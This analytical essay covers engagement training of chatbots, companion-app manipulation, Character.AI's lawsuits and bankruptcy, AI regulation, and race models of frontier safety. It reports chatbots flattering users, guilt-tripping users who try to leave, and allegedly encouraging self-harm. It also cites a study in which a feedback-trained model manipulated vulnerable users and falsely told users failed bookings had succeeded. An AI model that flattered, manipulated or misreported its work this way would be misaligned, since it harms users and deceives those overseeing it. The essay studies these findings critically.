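Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early account of this method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. Their reward models were versions of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million parameters. The training data came from 50 million partial conversations on Chai's app.

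Chai randomly gave some users a chatbot that used a reward model to pick the best of four replies, and gave others the same chatbot without the reward model. In one test, a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made the average conversation 51% longer. The largest gain reported in the paper was 70%. Chai also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days to see how many came back.

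| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention here is the share of users who were active on the 30th day after their first conversation. The changes are relative, so a 30.3% gain would raise 10% retention to about 13%.

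The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact gap between models is uncertain, but prolonging a conversation seems to be a different goal from getting users to return the next month. Users may have returned because the replies were better, in which case retention partly measures something they value.

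Chai tested its own product, and the paper reads like an unfinished draft, with placeholders where some numbers should be. Still, the experiment used large, randomly assigned groups, so it is good evidence that a company can train for engagement. It measured what users did on the app, not whether they were better off.

The method also doesn't need a frontier model. Irvine and colleagues found that ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. A lab that gives up frontier training but keeps a large audience can therefore use the method well. The finding also fits Goedecke's warning about big labs, which have even more conversations to learn from.

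Best-of-N selection is expensive, though. If the chatbot writes four replies to every message and conversations become 50% longer, it has to generate six times as much text. An app with margins as thin as MiniMax's could lose money this way. Chai settled on four replies partly because of this cost and partly because an extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. Training the chatbot to write high-scoring replies avoids the cost of generating drafts that are then discarded.

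### Which companies do this?

Meta has used engagement training on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 model and tested each public version on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

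Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples because it considered them too easy to exploit to train on directly. For instance, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and polite farewells were common.

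The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot shows what can happen when a company optimizes too hard for a reward model's score. The reward model trained on user conversations gave it a win rate of about 71% over the previous version, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then aimed to keep the win rate below 65%. This limit helps prevent errors in the reward model from reducing engagement, but it would do little for users if the model measured engagement accurately and the engagement itself were bad for them.

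The training may also have made the model worse at other tasks. Meta's seventh version scored 50.5% on a difficult math benchmark, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0%. That loss probably matters little in a chat app.

A shortage of money doesn't explain this or Meta's other consumer AI products. Slingshot AI, a much smaller company, also trains its mental-health chatbot, Ash, partly for return visits. Less is public about other companion apps, and Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika as opaque. Companies that make companion apps have a financial motive to train for return visits, but that doesn't establish how any particular company trains its models.

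### When users reward flattery

Focusing too much on users' short-term feedback can produce a flattering chatbot, even if the company doesn't measure how long people talk to it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The model praised users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

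OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

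Before release, people who tried the update in a small randomized test seemed to like it, but asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out if it has learned to flatter them. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by language models. In some conversations the user wanted support for a harmful habit, and in others the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that didn't work. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the habits and to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

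The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. But the result shows how a company could see good average ratings while its chatbot harms a small group.

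The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data helped little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the booking task, after another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models.

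Real users might give different ratings, and a company might notice behaviour this extreme. The simulation is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products. The GPT-4o update is evidence of a milder problem in a real product.

### Pressure on users who say goodbye

Companion apps often try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers checked the replies for tactics such as guilt, hints of something worth staying for, or a character grabbing the user's arm.

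| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish shows that companion apps don't have to behave this way, but the audit can't establish that engagement training caused the behaviour in the other five. Chai, which published a method for training on engagement, had the lowest rate of the five. Some characters may cling to users because of how their creators described them, or because the underlying model learned from fiction full of dramatic farewells.

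Most conversations also end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three other datasets. If the 37.4% rate applied there, users would meet these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, who said goodbye more often.

To test the tactics, the researchers asked 1,161 US adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person a randomly chosen reply. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

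Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, often to object. They didn't stay out of enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept talking after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

This experiment is the clearest evidence here that more engagement can go against what users want. The harm it shows is small, since even the most effective reply took up less than a minute and a half of people's time. But the experiment involved one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and guilt might be much more powerful after months with the same character.

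The tactics can also hurt the company. In a later experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A company that tracks monthly retention might therefore drop the tactics, while one that tracks session length might keep them. Needy and coercive messages drew the strongest reactions, so a company worried about losing customers may have less reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest.

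### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial described here, which used ordinary ChatGPT and modified voice versions rather than a companion app. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

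Loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or something else may have caused both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

The trial didn't randomize how long people talked to ChatGPT, so its findings about heavy use are equally consistent with heavy use causing loneliness and with loneliness causing heavy use. A bad month might also make someone both feel lonelier and turn to ChatGPT more.

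The trial did randomize the voice, so it partly tests engaging design. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than those using text. For a given amount of daily use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This suggests that a more engaging chatbot isn't always worse for people. But a comparison at equal use leaves out any harm from the extra time the voice led people to spend talking. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

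Averages may miss the people at greatest risk. Phang, Lampe and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional signals. A trial of about a thousand people may include very few such users.

Research on companion apps is also divided. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, which it linked to less contact with people. But *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, had earlier found that AI companions can ease loneliness by making people feel heard.

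Both sides could be right. A conversation might make someone feel better that night, while months of such conversations leave less time for friends. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) also describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use.

Companion apps may also be less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But the trial was small, and people assigned a companion may respond differently from people who seek one out.

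Some chatbot behaviour would be wrong even if the average user benefits. CoMPASS tests how chatbots respond to people who have withdrawn from human contact and become almost totally dependent on the chatbot. It is hard to defend encouraging these people to withdraw further just because other people find the product comforting.

### Does coming back mean that a chatbot helps?

The best argument for training on retention is that a mental-health chatbot can't help someone who stops using it after a day. Slingshot makes this argument for its chatbot, Ash. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the company rejects versions of Ash's instructions that do worse on safety or flattery tests, then chooses among the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. People who use Ash more also tend to have greater improvement in depression symptoms. This doesn't show that the extra use helped them, because people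 who are getting better may be more willing to continue.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compares different rewards for training Ash. The tests used 1,500 openings from real conversations, with a model playing the user from there. Rewarding replies only for getting users to agree achieved about 95% of the predicted retention gain from a mixture of 26 rewards, which also covered signs such as new insight. The 95% is approximate because the simulation is better at ranking methods than at measuring their effects. Still, the result suggests that a company interested only in retention could get most of the gain by making its chatbot more agreeable.

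The simulated users also showed fewer signs of distress when the chatbot sought agreement. But they wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that judged its chatbot by how distressed users sounded could easily mistake this for progress. Rewarding long messages instead drew out more distress and encouraged users to dwell on it.

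Slingshot then trained a model on the mixture of rewards and compared it with its existing chatbot for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model. Its users also expressed more insight, appreciation and positive emotion, and more often reported taking constructive action. They agreed with the chatbot more, which could reflect trust or flattery.

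This is the best evidence here that training for retention can be compatible with helping users, at least when a company also rewards signs of benefit. But Slingshot ran the test on its own product and didn't measure whether depression improved. The researchers considered symptom surveys impractical at that scale because they burden users and many people don't complete them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use the same method to pursue only engagement.

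A better test would randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without engagement training, then measure their loneliness, symptoms and time with other people over several months. It would need enough heavy users and vulnerable users to study each group separately. Chai, Meta and Slingshot have run randomized tests on thousands of users or more, so they could do much of this by following a smaller group from each test and paying them to complete surveys.

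## Who is responsible for safety at consumer AI companies outside the frontier?

When Character.AI switched to open-weight models after its 2024 deal with Google, it gave up control over the underlying model's training, but it still decided how its characters behaved and who could talk to them. The model's developer, the app stores and regulators could also have protected its users. Each knows only part of what happens between a user and a chatbot, so any of them may wrongly assume that someone else has checked the rest.

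### Who can check what

A base model is a pre-trained model that other companies adapt. Its developer chooses the training data, tests the model and trains it to refuse some requests. Large labs also write down how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes OpenAI's detailed guidelines and the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

A company that downloads an open-weight model can undo this training. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 forbids using the model to promote self-harm, but Meta can't see conversations on another company's servers or take back downloaded weights. A developer that keeps its weights private has more control. Qian and colleagues describe how customers upload their data to such a developer for fine-tuning, while the adapted model stays on the developer's machines. The developer could therefore look for harmful use and cut a customer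 off. A companion app loses this outside check if it moves from a closed model to an open one. Character.AI had previously trained its own models, so it didn't have this check.

The company that adapts the model has the most influence over the finished product. It writes the instructions, fine-tunes the model, filters replies, checks ages and decides what happens when a user mentions suicide. It can't rely on the developer's tests, which may cover single questions about self-harm but not a character that plays a jealous partner for weeks. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training, as it did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

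User-created characters leave another gap in responsibility for safety. Character.AI had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), far too many for staff to test by hand.

Apple and Google can reject an app, give it an age rating or remove it from their stores. But they don't see the app's conversations or control its website. Character.AI's website opened in September 2022, eight months before its mobile app reached the stores.

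Regulators usually act last. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a wrongful death suit in October 2024, when the product was two years old.

### Safety staff and young users

Little is publicly known about how many people worked on safety at Character.AI. Axios identified Jerry Ruoti as the company's head of trust and safety after the Google deal. Perella, then interim chief executive, told Axios that the company wanted its platform to be "engaging and safe". Losing its leading researchers didn't necessarily shrink the safety team, because moderating conversations and checking ages are different jobs from building models.

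Character.AI's finances give some idea of what it could afford. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that 404 Media found in the company's bankruptcy papers. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on compute and $2.5 million on pay and benefits for all its staff.

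Halving the compute bill did not free much money for safety, because the company was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026. It had also cut staff, and many other employees had left because they doubted its future. The figures don't show how many of those who left or were cut worked on safety.

Character.AI also introduced in-app ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. This somewhat supports the idea that a shortage of money pushes a company with an existing consumer app to earn more from its users' attention.

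Many of those users were children. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, and over 2.1 million of these (about 10%) listed an age under 18. The true number was probably higher, because until late 2025 the company relied on the birthdates users entered. If 10% of the accounts registered to adults also belonged to minors, the total would be about 4 million.

### Which alleged harms came before the deal

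In two of the best-known cases, the children died before the August 2024 deal. Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024, according to Newswav's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*. The founders still ran the company then, and it still trained its own models, so neither death can be an effect of the deal or of the switch to open-weight models.

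Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character that echoed his suicidal thoughts. Peralta's family alleged that characters had drawn her into sexual conversations. The Kentucky complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that Peralta had told the app of her suicidal intentions 55 times and that it did not alert her parents or seek help.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward, including the claim that the app was a defective product. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. At that early stage, the judge was deciding whether the allegations would be enough if true, and the case never reached trial.

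In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms. Conway dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC17 News reported that Character.AI and the families' lawyers later promised to keep working together on youth safety.

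The settlements left open whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and how to divide responsibility between an app company and a supplier of its technology. A Google spokesperson has denied that Google helped develop Character.AI's products, according to DoNews, a Chinese news site.

Other alleged harms came after the deal. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, and an unredacted version of the complaint became public that October. The complaint alleges that chatbots sometimes advised users to starve, injure or kill themselves, according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The conversations date from 2025, and some allegedly involved children. In October 2026, after the company had added safeguards, a journalist tried to reproduce this behaviour and could not (Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai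 chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

The timing doesn't show that the deal made the app more dangerous. Showing that would require comparing how often characters gave harmful replies before and after August 2024, and knowing which model wrote them. Character.AI's age check has been weak since the app launched, so the deal didn't cause that weakness.

### Limits on minors' use

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat starting November 24. It also began introducing technology to estimate or confirm users' ages. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes were romantic or violent.

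The limits were easy to get around at first. In December 2025, *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue a conversation.

Character.AI made this change more than a year after the Google deal, when it faced several lawsuits and state investigations. Legal pressure seems a more likely cause than any change in its models. The company had reason to delay, since the change turned away part of the audience it earned money from.

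### What a sale could undo

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). But the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

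The states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached an agreement. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would want from a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include age checks that don't rely only on birthdates, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The states also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

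The attorneys general were particularly worried about Character.AI's limits on minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that these limits are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported in November that a draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions.

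By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). It would also have received the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed one day before Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind Smirks and Pangs.

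Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer and that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards. The court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026.

Excluding minors' accounts from the sale protects only the children Character.AI has identified. The states believe it recorded many minors as adults, and those minors' conversations would go to the buyer. The buyer's commitment to safety would be much easier to enforce if the court wrote it into the order approving the sale.

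### Laws that depend on training compute

Whether laws on frontier AI cover a company depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

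California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on SB 53, shows what such a plan might cover, including monitoring after release, outside assessors and who in the company is responsible for each risk.

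A small companion company is very unlikely to reach these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the company fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and uses 1 billion tokens of its own:

original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰

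The original model is below both thresholds, and fine-tuning adds almost no compute. Starting from a larger model wouldn't normally change the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, the company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that level. At 1,000 tokens each, the 50 million conversations that Chai used would supply only 1% of that.

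SB 53 likewise covers only companies that use enough compute themselves, so downloading a frontier model does not bring a company under the law. Character.AI would also have been far below the revenue threshold, since its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year.

SB 53 also targets a different kind of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed a hundred teenagers in separate conversations would not meet that definition.

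### Laws that cover companion apps

California's SB 243 also took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state, whatever the size of the company or its model. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is AI if users could reasonably think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and the procedure must include referring users to crisis services.

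If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The word "knows" leaves a gap because a child can enter a false birthdate. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow that gap from January 2027 by requiring operating systems and app stores to send apps a user's age range. A company that receives the age range can't claim not to know that a user is a minor, but the range still depends on what someone entered when setting up the device.

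The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry is a study and creates no safety duties. The order didn't cover smaller companion companies such as Chai and PolyBuzz. The agency can still act against unfair or deceptive practices by a company of any size. Qian and colleagues note that it has begun requiring companies to stop making misleading claims about consumer AI products.

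Product liability law lets people sue over injuries from a defective product. A company might respond that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also protects chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that it doesn't, because the company's own model writes the replies.

The table shows how these rules apply to a small company that runs a companion app on an open-weight model and has users in California and the EU.

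| Rule | What brings a company under it | Does it cover the small company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, other rules | Offering a chatbot, or using AI to exploit people's age or vulnerability in harmful ways | Yes |
| SB 53 | Using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | No |
| SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot in California | Yes |
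| Consumer-protection law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Yes |
| Product liability | A defective product that injures someone | Probably, but the Character.AI cases settled before trial |

Many rules therefore apply to the small company, but most don't require it to have an outside expert test the chatbot before release, and lawsuits come after someone has been hurt.

Lawsuits also deter a company less when damages could exceed its assets, because it can't pay more than it has. Character.AI's sale and its $20 million license to Disney would raise about $52 million, less than it spent on compute in the first eight months of 2026. If injured users were owed $200 million, they could recover at most 26% from these proceeds, and less after other creditors took their share. Insurance or a wealthier defendant such as Google could cover some of the rest.

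### Is the problem the product or the size of the company?

Large labs have faced similar lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. A document from the Iowa Attorney General cites the Garcia ruling and a news report linking ChatGPT to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. These cases suggest the harm may come from the kind of conversation a chatbot allows, whichever company runs it.

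Character.AI's history supports this objection, since Peralta and Setzer died while the company was still trying to build leading models. Small companies also differ greatly from one another, as De Freitas and colleagues found when they tested how companion apps respond to goodbyes.

A fair comparison would account for the number and age of each company's users. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and settled five cases, or one for every 4 million users. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would produce 300 cases. But even an accurate count of lawsuits would measure harm poorly, because many families never sue and lawyers choose which cases to take.

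Size may still affect how cautious a company is. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google initially kept from the public because of safety concerns. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worried about products that could say anything, and that a startup could move faster. He wanted to "launch as fast as we can". His account suggests that a large company has more to lose from a harmful product, although Meta and OpenAI have released risky products too.

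The difference between frontier labs and smaller companies is clearer after something goes wrong. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days and had the money to keep working on the problem. Character.AI restricted minors' chats but went bankrupt less than a year later. Unless a court or regulator requires the restrictions, a new owner will decide whether to keep them.

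## Does concentration make frontier development safer?

A large lab has far more money to spend on safety than Character.AI had. Whether it does so depends partly on its competitors, since a lab with several close rivals may lose customers if it takes an extra month to test a model. Vipra and Korinek saw reasons to expect that having few frontier developers could make development either safer or less safe.

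### Why fewer developers might be safer

Competition can lead labs to skimp on safety research and release models too soon. With fewer rivals, a lab can take more time, and governments have longer to write rules. Regulators also have fewer companies to watch.

A dominant firm also bears more of the cost of its own accidents. Suppose an accident would put people off AI and cost the industry $10 billion in sales, and a lab could prevent it for $3 billion. A lab with a fifth of the market would lose only $2 billion in the accident, so the precaution wouldn't be worth paying for. A monopolist would lose the full $10 billion, so it would pay for the precaution. But if the accident also did $100 billion of damage to people who aren't customers, neither firm would have a financial reason to take that damage into account unless a court or regulator made it pay.

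The argument also depends on which developer leads. Vipra and Korinek preferred one responsible developer to a headlong race, but they warned that the profit motive could undermine the leading labs' promises to put safety first.

### Why fewer developers might be more dangerous

If banks, hospitals and shops all build on one model, they all inherit its errors and may not notice until the model is in use. Someone who tampered with its training data could affect them all. The developer could also put companies out of business by cutting off their access.

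A developer has less reason to fix problems with its product when customers can't switch to a competitor. A monopolist does tend to charge more and sell less, which could limit the harm if the product is dangerous. But it can also spend its profits on building more powerful models faster, in which case concentration wouldn't slow development.

Large labs may also gain influence over their regulators. They have more at stake and more to spend on lobbying, and strict rules can even help them, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law required every AI company to keep a safety team that costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026, but 31% of Character.AI's at its peak. Such a law might make products safer but also reduce the number of companies selling them.

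Vipra and Korinek therefore recommended keeping the market open to newcomers while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about haste mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

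A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains seε/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

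se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

Here µ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e is the enmity between the teams. If both are 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ rises to 2, both teams take full precautions. Halving e instead has the same effect.

With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with µ and e at 1 would take only a fifth of the possible precautions, making the chance of disaster 80%. Each team would win only one time in five without cutting its precautions further, so it has less to lose by making its wins riskier.

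The race is usually more dangerous when the teams know more about it. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

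Frontier labs can test each other's released models, so their situation is probably closest to the last row. When every lab knows the others' capabilities, the leader needs only enough of a head start to discourage the lab behind it, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes a tenth of the possible precautions. Two labs that are almost level could therefore be more dangerous than five labs with one far ahead. Having fewer frontier labs makes the race safer only if it also widens the leader's lead.

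The result about information is less certain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

### What changes when the teams are companies

A lab that loses customers can win them back with its next model, whereas the race is decided only once. Any single release therefore matters less, which should make labs less willing to take a serious risk to be first.

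A lasting lead would raise the stakes again, and a lab might get one by using its best models to develop the next generation. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives some support to this idea. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

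Armstrong and colleagues' model assigns each team's capability at random, but a lab has to buy much of its own. A lab that delays an AI release loses sales and can afford less compute for the next one. Caution is therefore a bigger disadvantage for a lab than for a team in the paper.

Labs can also increase sales by making their products safer. A bank, for example, won't pay for a coding agent that might delete its records. But this incentive exists only when customers can see the danger and dislike it. Users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them, and a bank has little reason to care whether its supplier's next model could help someone make a weapon.

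The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a lab can do damage before it releases anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

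Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. License-and-hire deals do something similar, though the engineers usually go on building models for the buyer. Poolside's departure removes one competitor but could make Nvidia a stronger competitor.

### Does expensive compute make labs more careful?

Jensen and colleagues let labs buy their capability. Each lab buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

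p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here, s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly more compute helps. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, and it can be negative if only safe systems perform well, as with self-driving cars.

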